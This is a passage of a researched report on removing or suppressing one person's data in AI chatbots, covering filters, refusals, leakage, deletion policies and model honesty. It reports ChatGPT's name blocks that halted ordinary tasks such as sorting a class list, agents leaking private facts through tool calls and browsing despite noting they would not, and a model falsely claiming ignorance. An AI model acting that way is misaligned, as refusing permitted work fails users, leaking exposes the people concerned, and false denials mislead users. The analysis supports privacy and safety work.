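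X describes the edited model as temporary, but under its proposed rules only a failed test triggers the replay that deletes the data exactly, so an edit that passed could stay in place permanently. That would be a mistake on the present evidence, because Chen and colleagues' edited models passed simple questioning while more than half of the details could still be recovered. To make the edit temporary, the company would have to schedule the replay whatever the tests found.

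### Removal or suppression

An approximate edit counts as suppression if there is no guarantee that the data have left the weights, but it is harder to reverse than a filter, which an operator can switch off in a moment. Undoing an edit takes further training or expert access to the model, unless the company has kept the old weights, which it should delete. The edited model's distance from a control model gives a better idea of what a method achieves than the label "suppression" does. On the Enron data, gradient ascent was much nearer to hiding the details than to removing them. RMU was nearer to removal, but it left a model few people would want to use. Xu and colleagues note in their survey that changing the parameters does not in itself establish success.

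European regulators have been cautious about editing. France's CNIL prefers retraining, which Shrishak's expert report for the European Data Protection Board calls effective. The German authorities' guidance could allow an edit if the company can show that nobody could restore the data. An edit could help a company pass the Board's test for anonymous models, but most of the edits in Chen and colleagues' study would be unlikely to pass if outsiders can train the model further.

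Grasshoff and colleagues note that a company using approximate methods has to verify the result and that there is no standard way to do so. Hutson and colleagues think such methods often lack the precision that strict deletion laws require. Both are objections to treating an edit as the final answer to Bos's request, but they apply much less to using one to protect her until a retrained model is ready.

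That protection is probably worth having for her health record, which the model may have seen several times in a small collection. But the model may never have memorised her address. If it hasn't, gradient ascent would train it on the address once more and might leave the address with a conspicuously low probability, giving an expert with access to the weights a new clue. The company should therefore look for signs of memorisation before it edits anything.

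## How reliably filters and refusals hold data back

Until a retrained model is ready, Bos depends on the company to suppress her data. If a stranger asks the chatbot "Where does Anneke Bos live?", the company can intervene at five points. It can check the question before the model receives it, put an instruction in the model's prompt, train the model to refuse, alter its word choices as it writes, or check the finished answer.

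### Two early studies

Most research on unlearning has concentrated on editing the weights. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tested whether simpler safeguards could do as well. They used a prompt to tell several models to answer as if they had never known the Harry Potter books, then asked 300 questions about the books. GPT-4 rated how much knowledge of the story each answer showed. The instruction halved the score of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. A similar instruction had no effect on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. The TOFU result is more relevant to Bos, who is much closer to an obscure author than to Harry Potter. But most of the filters that checked answers on TOFU blocked over 90% of those about the authors to be forgotten.

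Thaker and colleagues suggested prompting as a temporary measure until a company can edit its model. They assumed that users are curious but don't try to defeat the safeguards.

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues had already found a weakness in filters that look for exact copies (*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, 2022). Their filter checked each token as a model wrote, and made the model pick another if the token would complete a ten-token sequence from the training data. Storing every such sequence from 800 gigabytes of text would have taken 40.5 gigabytes, so they stored only those that occurred many times, which took 1.6 gigabytes.

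The software prevented exact copying of the stored sequences, but the models often produced nearly the same text with a different spelling, punctuation mark or space. Many of the near-copies that remained were lists of numbers. GitHub's programming assistant Copilot had a filter that blocked suggestions matching public code for about 150 characters. Near-copies also got through this filter, even when the researchers did not try to produce them.

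Neither filter would do much to protect Bos's address. It appeared once in the training data, so it would not be among the stored sequences, and it is far shorter than 150 characters.

### Checking the question

A check on incoming questions needs some description of what users must not learn. The simplest is a list of names. *ICCU* describes a system that works from meaning instead:

1. The operator collects questions about the data to be withheld, and software sorts them into groups with similar meanings.
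2. A language model writes a short rule describing each group. The system keeps the rules and the centre of each group, and discards the questions.
3. When a user asks something, an embedding model turns the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If the question is far from every group, it goes straight to the chatbot.
4. If it is close to one, a language model reads the three nearest rules and decides whether the question matches. If it does, the user gets a refusal.

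In a test with Llama 3 8B, the system refused 92.5% of questions about 20 TOFU authors and wrongly refused 0.6% of questions about the other authors. It added about 84 milliseconds to the response time for covered questions and 2 for harmless ones, because most harmless questions never reached the fourth step. For covered exam questions, which were longer, the delay rose to about 200 milliseconds, which few users would notice. When deletion requests came in 20 rounds of five authors each, the refusal rate for earlier authors changed by at most two percentage points, and wrongful refusals stayed between 2% and 5%.

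Some of the misses follow from design choices. The developers set the distance limit to include at least 95% of the covered questions, which lets up to 5% skip the rules. The system also lets a question through when the language model doesn't give a clear yes or no. A company with a legal duty to withhold the data should probably block those questions instead.

The researchers wrote the rules from the same questions they used in the main test, so they also tried paraphrases and machine translations. For comparison they used a small classifier, a program trained on examples of covered and harmless questions. These are the results for the 20 authors:

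| Form of the question | Covered questions refused by the classifier | Covered questions refused by ICCU | Harmless questions refused by ICCU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 100% | 92.5% | 0.6% |
| Paraphrased | 92.0% | 94.0% | 1.4% |
| Spanish | 71.7% | 94.0% | 0.9% |
| French | 49.2% | 93.8% | 1.8% |
| Italian | 17.0% | 93.7% | 1.4% |
| Portuguese | 11.5% | 92.5% | 1.0% |
| Russian | 11.3% | 94.5% | 4.9% |
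| Chinese | 6.7% | 90.7% | 27.7% |

The classifier scored perfectly in English but caught only one in fifteen covered questions in Chinese. ICCU remained effective across languages because its embedding model is multilingual, though it refused more than a quarter of the harmless questions in Chinese. The six languages tested did not include Dutch, which Bos's neighbours would use.

The paper says the system has a privacy advantage because it discards the original data and nobody can recover that data from the rules. This claim is plausible for the paper's own example, a rule about making dangerous chemical or biological agents, but doubtful for a rule about one person. A rule for recognising questions about Bos's epilepsy would have to mention both Bos and epilepsy, so the company would be keeping a very short health record on her.

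### Instructions and trained refusals

If the question gets past the first check, the model receives it together with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. The operator can easily add a line about Bos, and it takes effect at once, but the model may not follow it. *GUARD* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely answers about two TOFU authors overlapped with the original answers, where 1 means the same wording. An instruction to withhold the information lowered the overlap from 0.99 to 0.59 for Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.41 for a model that had never been trained on information about them. The instruction had no useful effect on a smaller model, OPT-2.7B (0.75 before, 0.76 after).

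Telling a model to forget something can also worsen its answers to unrelated questions. When Thaker and colleagues told Llama 2 7B to forget Harry Potter, its accuracy on a test of common sense fell from 58% to 19%. The Llama 2 models are old and fairly weak, and GPT-4 followed the instruction better than any of them in the same study. A current chatbot would probably do better still.

ICCU has a second version that puts only the rules relevant to a question into the system prompt, so the prompt doesn't have to list everyone who has ever asked for deletion. With Qwen3 14B, it refused between 89% and 97% of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, and the model's score on the MMLU exam fell only from 74.7 to 73.3. In the variant for open questions, the model says whether a rule applies and, in the same output, drafts an answer as if there were no rules. The software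 discards the draft if the model says one does. This saves a second run of the model, but Bos's address could appear in the raw output, and in any log of it, each time the system correctly refuses to give it.

Training the model to refuse adds no extra step, and so no delay, when a user asks something. But it changes the weights, which carries much the same risks as the edits in the previous section. In Deng and colleagues' comparison, one such method lowered the overlap for Llama 2 to 0.18 with little damage to other answers. With OPT-2.7B, though, it also lowered the overlap on authors the model was supposed to remember, from 0.88 to 0.64.

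A method called LUNAR redirects a model's internal representations towards those it has when it cannot answer a question. The ICCU researchers applied it to three successive deletion requests covering hazardous knowledge. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the biology questions fell from 70% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but its score on MMLU, a general exam, also fell from 61 to 28. Qwen3 14B's MMLU score fell less, from 75 to 61, but so did its biology accuracy, from 80% to 45%. The researchers were promoting a rival system and may not have tuned LUNAR as carefully as its inventors would, but a chatbot company could not use a method that makes a model refuse almost every exam question.

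### Changing the choice of words

The operator's software can also change the probabilities of the possible next tokens before picking one. GUARD, proposed by Deng and colleagues, first uses a classifier to detect questions about withheld data. For each one, it finds the most similar question in a stored copy of that data and takes the key phrases from the stored answer. While the model writes, GUARD tracks several possible continuations and drops any that contain one of those phrases or a word close to it in meaning.

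This brought the overlap on TOFU down to 0.39, close to the 0.41 scored by the model that had never seen the authors, and left answers about other authors unchanged. The system works only by keeping the questions and answers it is supposed to make the model forget. In Bos's case, the company would have to store her address and diagnosis in a form the chatbot's software can search at any time.

Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, use two small helper models instead of a list. One has trained on the data to be withheld and the other has not. For each possible next token, the software calculates

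new score = large model's score + α · (score without the data − score with the data)

where the scores are the numbers a model converts into probabilities and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the large model gives Bos's old street a probability of 90%. The helper that trained on her data gives it 50%, and the other gives it 0.1%. With α = 1.5, a value that worked well in the tests, the street's probability drops to about 0.03%, if the helpers agree on the relative chances of all the other words. Where the helpers agree completely, nothing changes.

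The results on TOFU came very close to those of a retrained model, even when the helpers had only a billion weights each. The method was less effective at stopping a model from repeating news articles word for word. Adding two helpers of that size to a model with 70 billion weights would increase computation by about 3%. Because the helpers can run alongside the large model, the measured delay was generally below 0.1%.

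The first helper is awkward because, to protect Bos, the company would have to train a new model on her health record after she had withdrawn her consent to such training. The company might defend this as a security measure, but a regulator could reasonably call it a new breach.

### Checking the answer

The last check is applied to the model's output. Thaker and colleagues compared four output filters on TOFU. Two used a language model to check whether the text was about anyone on a list, one was a trained classifier, and one searched for the names.

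| Filter | 2 authors: covered answers stopped | 2 authors: other questions answered correctly | 20 authors: covered answers stopped | 20 authors: other questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95% | 99.8% | 92.2% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 82.5% | 75.3% | 92.5% | 21.2% |
| Classifier | 97% | 99% | 97% | 93% |
| Name search | 100% | 100% | 92% | 100% |

Llama 2 did worst with a list of ten authors. It blocked 99.5% of the answers about them, but it also blocked nine-tenths of the correct answers about everyone else. GPT-4 was a much better judge, but using it would require sending the chatbot's answers to another company. Thaker and colleagues note that a hospital could not do this with patient records.

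Searching for names looks excellent here because the invented authors have distinctive names and nearly every question includes exactly one of them. But real people share names, so a filter that blocks every answer containing "Anneke Bos" would also block answers about a professor or a shopkeeper with the same name. ChatGPT's blocking of certain names was similarly blunt. A filter that blocks only answers containing both her name and her old street would make far fewer of these mistakes, but the company would have to store both.

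Some answers contain nothing for a filter to recognise. If a user asks "Does Anneke Bos have epilepsy?" and the model answers "Yes", the answer includes neither a name nor a diagnosis. Thaker and colleagues had the same problem with multiple-choice questions, where each answer was a single letter, so they switched to checking the question. An operator could also give the filter the question and answer together.

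Checking the answer affects speed differently from checking the question, because chatbots usually display text as the model produces it, while a filter needs at least a full sentence to check. The operator can hold the text back until it has been checked, which makes users wait longer for the first words, or display it immediately and risk that someone reads an address before the filter deletes it.

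### Indirect questions

Nearly all TOFU questions contain a name, so we can infer little from the high scores above about questions without one. For example, someone could ask which member of a certain Utrecht rowing club had to stop driving in 2019, and a filter that checks for listed names wouldn't catch the question. If the model replied "Anneke Bos", a filter looking for her address or diagnosis wouldn't catch the answer either, though the user might have learned what he wanted.

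*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI systems that carry out tasks, also points out that several answers can each comply with the rules but together disclose something that none of them discloses alone. One answer might mention Bos's medication and another the year she gave up driving, and a filter that judges each answer separately would pass both.

Models are good at inferring sensitive information. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) gave each of four models 1,000 tasks in which individually harmless pieces of information pointed to a sensitive conclusion when combined. The final answers disclosed that conclusion 89% of the time. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the rate was still 81%. A matching filter would have had no copy of the conclusion to compare with the answer.

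Bogen and colleagues make a related argument that suppression is bound to be imperfect, because it would require anticipating what people might do with an answer in a practically unlimited number of situations. A company can write a rule about Bos's diagnosis, but it can hardly write one for every fact that could help a neighbour work it out.

### What the error rates mean in use

Even a very accurate filter makes many mistakes when the data it looks for are rare. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers, 100 of which contain data the company must withhold. A filter that catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest would correctly block 99 answers and wrongly block about 1,000.

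| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 answers with covered data | 99 | 1 |
| 999,900 harmless answers | about 1,000 | about 998,900 |

About ten of every eleven blocked answers are harmless. On TOFU, ICCU blocked 92.5% of covered answers and 0.6% of harmless ones. At those rates, the system would stop 92 or 93 of the 100 covered answers, miss seven or eight, and block about 6,000 harmless ones. The real number of harmless blocks would probably be lower, because most of what people ask chatbots looks nothing like a question about a private person.

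A second filter would help if its mistakes were independent of the first's. Two filters that each miss 1% of covered answers would then together miss only one in 10,000, but they would also block about 2,000 harmless answers per million answers. In practice, they are likely to fail on some of the same answers, such as the bare "Yes".

The 99% is also an average over many users, and Bos is worried about one, a stalker. If each of his attempts had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give him a 63% chance of getting her address at least once. Attempts aren't independent, so the real chance could be lower or higher. A filter may block every version of his question, or it may have a gap that lets the same wording through every time.

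### Reasoning text and tool calls

Many models now write reasoning before they answer. Users may see all of it, a summary or nothing, but the operator's logs may contain the whole text. A filter that reads only the final answer does not check the reasoning.

The amount that leaks in a model's reasoning varies widely between models. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026), between 3% and 49% of complete replies contained protected records in the reasoning but not in the answer. Turning reasoning on for Qwen3 8B reduced leaks in the final answers from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies then leaked in the reasoning, the answer or both. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked in its answers, yet half of its replies exposed protected records. The larger Gemma 4 model exposed them in only 3% of its replies.

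Telling the model to keep personal data out of its reasoning made no significant difference for any model in that study. In an earlier study, *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), models told to write placeholders instead of real details still included at least one real detail in their reasoning between 19% and 78% of the time. Some models also confused the reasoning with the answer and carried text from the reasoning into the answer. Removing the real details from the reasoning made the models noticeably less useful.

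Summarizing a model's reasoning doesn't reliably prevent leaks either. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed a password in its answers but often did in the reasoning summaries Google gives developers. Based on this evidence, an operator should run its output filter over the reasoning as well.

Agents, AI systems that use other software to carry out tasks, create more ways for data to leak. Suppose a user asks one to send Bos a birthday card. The model might fill in her old address from memory on a courier's website, then report "Done, the card is on its way." The output filter would not flag that message, because it doesn't contain the address.

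*AgentLeak* (2026) tested five models on 100 scenarios each and found that they passed sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios. In more than 65% of scenarios, sensitive data escaped through a tool or a system log while the answer to the user contained none. Those who can then read the data include the tool's operator, anyone who runs a company network the request passes through, and services that combine data from several tools, according to *ToolMinimize* (2026). An agent that hands part of a job to another agent typically passes on the entire conversation, even if the second agent needs only a small part of it.

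An agent can disclose a fact through its actions, without writing it down. In *AgentTell* (2026), agents that browse the web learned a private fact and then visited a site where their choices could reveal it. In 784 of the 1,383 sessions where the agent had noted beforehand that it would not share the fact, its behaviour revealed it. One agent wrote that it was moving on without sharing which subscription a user had, then opened the help page for that subscription. If an agent that had read about Bos's epilepsy chose a pharmacy's page on epilepsy drugs, that would be just as revealing, and a text filter would have no text to check.

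Most of these experiments placed the private data in the prompt or let the agent look it up, so they measure how well models withhold data they have just read. A model has to recall Bos's address from its weights before leaking it, so leak rates may be lower for memorised data. The leaks would still take the same routes, and a company that filters only the visible answer would miss them.

### When someone else has the weights

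Grasshoff and colleagues note that determined users have got past such safeguards. They doubt that these measures can play a vital part in erasure, except in an emergency when every alternative would be disproportionate.

Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the question check, the system prompt, the helper models or the output filter, because these are all separate from the weights file. They work on the company's servers because the company's software sends every question and answer through them. A trained refusal is stored in the weights, but the holder can try to undo it by training the model further, as people can with an edited model.

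Deng and colleagues' experiments show that an output filter can reduce repetition of text without changing the underlying model. On the news articles in the MUSE benchmark, the filter cut a score for word-for-word repetition from 58.4 to 1.1. They also tested for signs of the articles in the probabilities the model assigns to words. A model that had never seen the articles would score 0 on this test, but the original model scored −99.8 both with and without the filter. Deng and colleagues warn that the test can be unreliable, but the unchanged score is to be expected because the filter doesn't change the model's probabilities. Anyone who has the weights can calculate those probabilities directly.

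Thaker and colleagues therefore consider filters and instructions suitable only where users reach the model through the company's own service.

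## What a model should answer, and what a refusal reveals

Suppose the company's filter catches a stranger's question about where Anneke Bos lives. The chatbot still has to give some reply, and some replies would let the stranger work out that she had asked for deletion. The table compares five replies, assuming the model could have produced the address.

| Reply | What the stranger learns | Is it true? | Effect on other people called Anneke Bos |
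|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't answer because of a privacy request" | Someone of that name has made a request | Yes | They appear to have made it |
| "I don't give out private people's home addresses" | Nothing about her, if everyone gets the same reply | Yes, if the rule really is general | Their addresses get the same protection, and other questions about them still work |
| "I don't know" | Nothing, as long as he believes it | No | If the filter goes by name, the chatbot also denies knowing a professor's published work |
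| "Anneke Bos lives at [address removed]" | The model produced an address, though perhaps a wrong one | Yes | Only their addresses disappear from answers |
| The chat stops with an error | Something is unusual about the name | It contains no false statement about her, but looks like a technical fault | The chatbot fails at any task involving the name |

When someone asks for an address, the best of these responses is to refuse under a general rule. That refusal is true whether or not Bos ever wrote to the company. Masking is nearly as good, but the words around the gap can give the answer away. "Anneke Bos takes [medicine removed] to prevent seizures" hides very little. The gap also has to be visible. If the software filled it with an invented address, the answer would be false and might send a stalker to someone else's home.

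### The names ChatGPT would not produce

The abrupt stop is probably the worst of the five, and ChatGPT users saw it in late 2024. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the chat ended immediately if a user's message contained the name "David Mayer". Questions about the American law professors Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley caused the same error, as did the name of Brian Hood, who had complained about false statements ChatGPT produced about him. Mind Matters also discusses Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority, and suggests that each of these people might have asked for restrictions on information about them.

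OpenAI responded on 3 December. It told *The Guardian* that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer, according to ZME Science. Mind Matters, citing the journalist Devin Coldewey, quotes a company statement that internal privacy tools had flagged the name and that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. Neowin's *OpenAI finally reveals why ChatGPT won't say "David Mayer"* reported that the cause was a glitch unrelated to the GDPR or to any personal request. These accounts could all be true if a tool meant to protect people's privacy flagged the wrong name, but they don't explain why ChatGPT refused to say the other names.

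Outsiders tested names to try to work out the rest. A report in the AI Incident Database notes that both professors' work is cited in *The New York Times*' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, but the names of other authors cited there caused no error. Neither did the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023. So a complaint, even a lawsuit, did not automatically lead to a block. Hood's case fits the theory best, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* concluded that OpenAI had apparently programmed ChatGPT to break on certain names in response to problems like his.

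Blocking the name David Mayer drew attention to people who had it. Reddit users suspected David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, who had to tell *The Guardian* that he had never asked for his name to be removed and had had no contact with OpenAI. Techdirt suggested a theatre historian named David Mayer, who had been confused on terrorist watch lists with a Chechen member of ISIS who sometimes used that name. If OpenAI's account is right, neither man had anything to do with the block, yet it led strangers to discuss their private affairs.

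The block also interfered with ordinary tasks. One user changed their name in ChatGPT to David Mayer, and the chatbot would not acknowledge it, according to Futurism's *Blame John Mayer*. Kowatek's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* gives the example of a teacher who could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list because a pupil had that name. It adds that website owners could deliberately keep ChatGPT from processing a page by including a blocked name in its text.

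OpenAI had lifted the Mayer block by Monday 2 December, although Techdirt still got an error for Brian Hood. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, takes a different approach from the block and lets a model process private details that the user has supplied. In one example from OpenAI (2025), a user uploads a school's alumni directory and asks for a table of names, class years and phone numbers. The model should produce the table because the user already has the information. Refusing counts as a violation, so by the same reasoning ChatGPT should sort the teacher's class list, whoever is on it.

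### How a block can disclose a request

How much a stranger can infer from a block depends on how often the chatbot also blocks questions about people who never asked for anything. Let r be the share of people who have made a deletion request, a the probability of a block when someone asks about one of them, and b the probability of a block for anyone else. If a question about someone leads to a block, the probability that this person has made a request is

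r·a / (r·a + (1 − r)·b)

Suppose one person in 10,000 has made a request, and the company keeps a list of the names of those who have. Its filter blocks 99% of questions about people on the list and mistakenly blocks 0.1% of questions about anyone else. Before asking, the stranger has no reason to put the chance that Bos made a request above 0.01%. One block raises that chance to 9%, and a second raises it to 99% if the filter's mistakes are independent.

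Suppose the chatbot refuses 95% of questions about any private person's address, and the list only raises this to 99% for people like Bos. After a refusal, the chance that she made a request is still about 0.01%. If a and b are equal, the formula reduces to r, so the stranger learns nothing from the refusal.

A narrow filter can reveal more than the existence of a deletion request. Suppose a filter blocks only statements connecting Bos with epilepsy. A user who asks whether she has asthma gets the answer "I have no information about that", but when he asks about epilepsy, the model refuses to answer. He now has good reason to think she has epilepsy. Blocking every answer about her would hide the diagnosis, but it would make the request much easier to notice and would also block answers about the professor and the shopkeeper who share her name. A company that filters person by person has to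 choose between these harms. It can avoid much of the problem by having its model refuse to discuss any private individual's health.

In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti and colleagues (2023) found that the components around a model can leak private information that the model alone would not. For example, filtering a model's outputs can reduce privacy, in some cases allowing near-perfect membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. This could happen because blocking a passage that matches the training data confirms that the company trained on it.

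A block on a name is weaker evidence, because the company may have added Bos to its list as a precaution, without finding any trace of her in the model. The stranger would learn that she had probably complained, but he could not be sure that the company had trained on her address.

Other components can leak information too. Debenedetti and colleagues found that some attacks could reveal inputs a system received after training, and that filters used to clean training data make what happens to one user's data depend on another's. Response times may also leak information. ICCU, the system that checks questions by their meaning, takes slightly longer on covered questions than on harmless ones, and software could measure the difference even if the chatbot always replied in the same words. An operator could add a short delay to the harmless questions to make the times equal.

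Deletion can have the same effect as blocking, as in the before-and-after attacks that Grasshoff and colleagues describe. In Bos's case, a neighbour could make a much simpler comparison. If the chatbot gave him her old address in February and refused in April, he could guess that she had objected in between, and he would still have the address. Handling many requests in one batch makes it harder to tell when any one person objected, and introducing a general rule at the same time would change the answers about everyone.

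The list is dangerous because it identifies in one file the people who most wanted a company to forget them, perhaps along with the facts they wanted forgotten. Scrambling the names with a standard one-way code would help only a little, because a thief could scramble the names in a phone book the same way and look for matches. A secret key stored on another machine would protect the list better, but someone at the company would still have access to both.

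### General rules or a list of names

The CNIL prefers general rules to a "blacklist" of names, and following that preference would avoid many of these problems. Where an answer isn't supposed to give personal data, software should detect them and replace them with pseudonyms. For this the regulator suggests named entity recognition, which finds names, places and similar items in text. A chatbot writing a history of rowing in Utrecht could then describe the club that published the members' list without giving any member's address.

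If general rules are not enough, the CNIL accepts a list, provided the company keeps it secure and assesses how the filter affects the system's outputs. In particular, the company should check whether the list changes the statistical pattern of the answers in a way that makes membership inference easier, which could allow others to identify people who have objected. In the formula above, this is the case in which a is much larger than b.

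Bos may not need to be on a list, since a general rule could cover both home addresses and diagnoses. Mario Costeja González, who wanted Google to hide two old notices about a property auction, would be harder to protect this way. Chatbots have good reasons to discuss property auctions, so no sensible general rule would block them. The company would have to write a rule about him specifically, with the risk of disclosure that carries.

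Another reason to avoid a list is that people share names. The CNIL recommends inviting applicants to supply extra details that tell them apart, and the company may use these only to handle their request. Bos could give her year of birth or her old street. The filter would then make fewer mistakes about other people, but the company would hold more information about her, and a refusal based on those details would disclose more.

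A general rule against disclosing personal data could block a legitimate request for a plumber's phone number, and software that looks for addresses could miss "the yellow house opposite the windmill". If the company also needs a list of specific data to withhold, refusals based on the list should have the same wording as refusals based on the general rule. Otherwise a user could tell which of the two applied.

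### Whether a model may claim not to know

Answering "I don't know" could help Bos by hiding her deletion request, even if the company gave that answer only to questions about her. Chatbots truthfully say the same about millions of people, so a stranger would have little reason to suspect a request. But if the model can produce her address, the answer is false, and published rules from two leading developers weigh against giving it.

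*Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, says that Claude need not give its reasons for declining a task but "should be transparent about the fact that it isn't helping" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*). The same passage warns against deliberately giving a worse answer while implying that it is the best Claude can do. A false "I don't know" fits that description closely, but a refusal under a general rule does not. Claude could refuse to give Bos's address without mentioning whether she had made a request.

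OpenAI's October 2025 Spec covered a related problem, how to protect an operator's confidential instructions. In its example, the instructions forbid the word "delve" and a user asks whether they mention it. "Yes" would reveal the instructions and "No" would be a lie, so the model should answer "Sorry, I can't help with that." The Spec allowed lying only as a last resort, when even a refusal might reveal the secret. Even then, either the lie had to be strictly necessary to protect something that higher-level instructions had explicitly made confidential, or the user had to be clearly trying in bad faith to extract those instructions.

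A company might try to use that exception for Bos by giving the model a confidential instruction not to discuss her. But the lie would not be strictly necessary, because the company can have the model refuse to discuss anyone, so that refusing to discuss Bos reveals nothing about her.

OpenAI has since revised the document, adding a section in August called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). The version of 29 October, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, makes honesty and transparency one of five central values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.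 He also finds that the description of its highest-level rules, which users and developers cannot override, now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information. A model that followed both the honesty and the privacy principles would openly refuse to reveal such information.

Bos herself may ask the chatbot whether it has deleted her data. Under the new Spec, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model must not claim that something has been stored, deleted or forgotten unless it knows this. The rule appears in a section on memories and other context, but the reasoning applies equally to training data. A chatbot normally has no access to the company's deletion records and no reliable way to inspect its own weights, so it should refer her to the company. If the company finds that the model has memorised her data, the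 CNIL says it must tell her so. The company can also check who she is before it replies, whereas the chatbot cannot easily distinguish Bos from a stalker who types her name.

The chatbot cannot reliably tell a stalker from an old friend, so the company would have to deceive everyone who asked about Bos in order to deceive the stalker. The best argument for a false answer is that it seems to do the stalker very little wrong and may keep Bos safe. But if users learned that "I don't know" was sometimes a lie, they would also have less reason to believe it when they asked about a drug interaction.

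Training a model to claim ignorance also doesn't work very reliably. In Chen and colleagues' study, adding a few examples to the question brought back some of the details that such training had hidden. A user who first got "I don't know" and then the address would also learn that someone had tried to hide it. A trained refusal could fail in the same way, but the first answer would not have been false.

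Sometimes "I don't know" is true. The model may never have memorised Bos's address, and a model retrained without it may be unable to produce it. The company often can't be certain whether the model can produce the address, so the safer answer is "I don't give out private people's home addresses", which is true either way. That answer is also true when an output filter substitutes it for what the model wrote. A filter that replaced a correct address with "I don't know" would mislead the stranger as much as a model trained to write those words.

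Published rules do not guarantee any of this behaviour. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and OpenAI says that its deployed models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec.

### Public figures

A rule that protects private people must still allow a model to answer questions about public ones. Under OpenAI's October 2025 Spec, whether a model should answer depends on the information requested and the person's role. If a user asks for the phone number and email address of Toronto's mayor, the model should give her office details but not her personal mobile number. Refusing to give either would break the rules. Under the same Spec, a model should list estate agents in Plano, Texas, with their business contact details.

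A block on a name cannot make these distinctions. Zittrain had recently written in *The Atlantic* about regulating AI, and Scorza helped run the authority that enforces data protection law in Italy. Users had good reasons to ask about both men's work, yet the chatbot stopped responding when it reached their names. European law doesn't require such a broad block, because the right to erasure has an exception for freedom of expression and information.

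Hood's complaint was different because he objected to false statements. Blocking his name stops the chatbot from repeating them, but it also stops it from giving an accurate account of him. The GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected, and the CNIL accepts filters as a way to honour that right too. An operator could block the false claim or supply the correct facts. Either would probably serve Hood and anyone looking him up better than an error message.

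The public also has an interest in knowing that a company withholds information about some people, since a politician could otherwise have an embarrassing episode removed without anyone noticing. A refusal that mentioned the request would reveal this, but it would also expose Bos. The company could instead publish how many requests it had granted and how many came from public officials, without naming anyone.

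If Bos became mayor of Utrecht, the chatbot should answer questions about her decisions and official expenses. Her old address would still be private, and so would her epilepsy, unless she had spoken about it publicly or it affected her ability to do the job. But a refusal to discuss her health would be more noticeable, because the chatbot would answer nearly every other question about her. To keep users from taking the refusal as a sign of illness, the company would have to apply the same rule to other mayors whose health was not public knowledge.

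## How long deletion takes in practice

Bos depends on these refusals until no model in use contains her data. How long that takes depends on when the company next trains a model from scratch, when it retires the old one and who else has a copy. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all let people keep some of their data out of future training, but they promise much less about models they have already trained.

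### What the companies promise

Suppose Bos had uploaded her health record to one of these companies' chatbots while it had permission to train on her chats, and had then withdrawn that permission. Anthropic explains the consequences most plainly. It says in *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* that it leaves new and stored chats out of future training runs, but that the data stay in any run that has already started and in models it has already trained. If she opted out the day after a run began, Anthropic could still release a new model months later that had been trained on her record.

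OpenAI makes a narrower promise in *How your data is used to improve model performance*. It will not train on new conversations after a user opts out, but it does not promise this for older ones. If the user later gives an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on that whole conversation. Google has a similar exception in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Users can keep future chats out of training by turning off Keep Activity, but if they then send feedback, Google also receives up to 24 hours of their recent chats. As of July 2025, Meta's objection form covered a person's public posts and AI chats and applied to "future development and improvement" of its models. Meta may still use photos or captions about that person that other people have posted.

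Legally, switching off training is often closer to an objection than to a withdrawal of consent, because OpenAI and Google both claim a legitimate interest in training on ordinary chats. Google does ask for consent before using audio and Gemini Live recordings to improve its services, which is more like the box Bos ticked. If a user withdraws that consent, Google promises not to use future recordings this way.

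Deleting a chat does not always delete every copy of it. Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, the company removes deleted chats within 30 days, unless it needs them for legal or security reasons or has already de-identified them and separated them from the user's account for training. Bos's record could fall under the last exception. Removing her name might not make it anonymous, because a record with her age, town and medication could still identify her.

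If its human reviewers have seen a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user deletes the original. Anthropic and Meta have said they will not use deleted chats for future training, as MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) and Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported. If a user allows training and does not delete their data, Anthropic keeps it for five years.

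Bos's address is a different case because she never gave it to the company. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes erasure as stopping information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses, and doesn't mention changing the weights. The requester fills in a form with the personal details, links to chats that contain them, reasons for removal and proof of identity. OpenAI then weighs factors such as the person's role in public life, the age and sensitivity of the information, and the effect on their safety.

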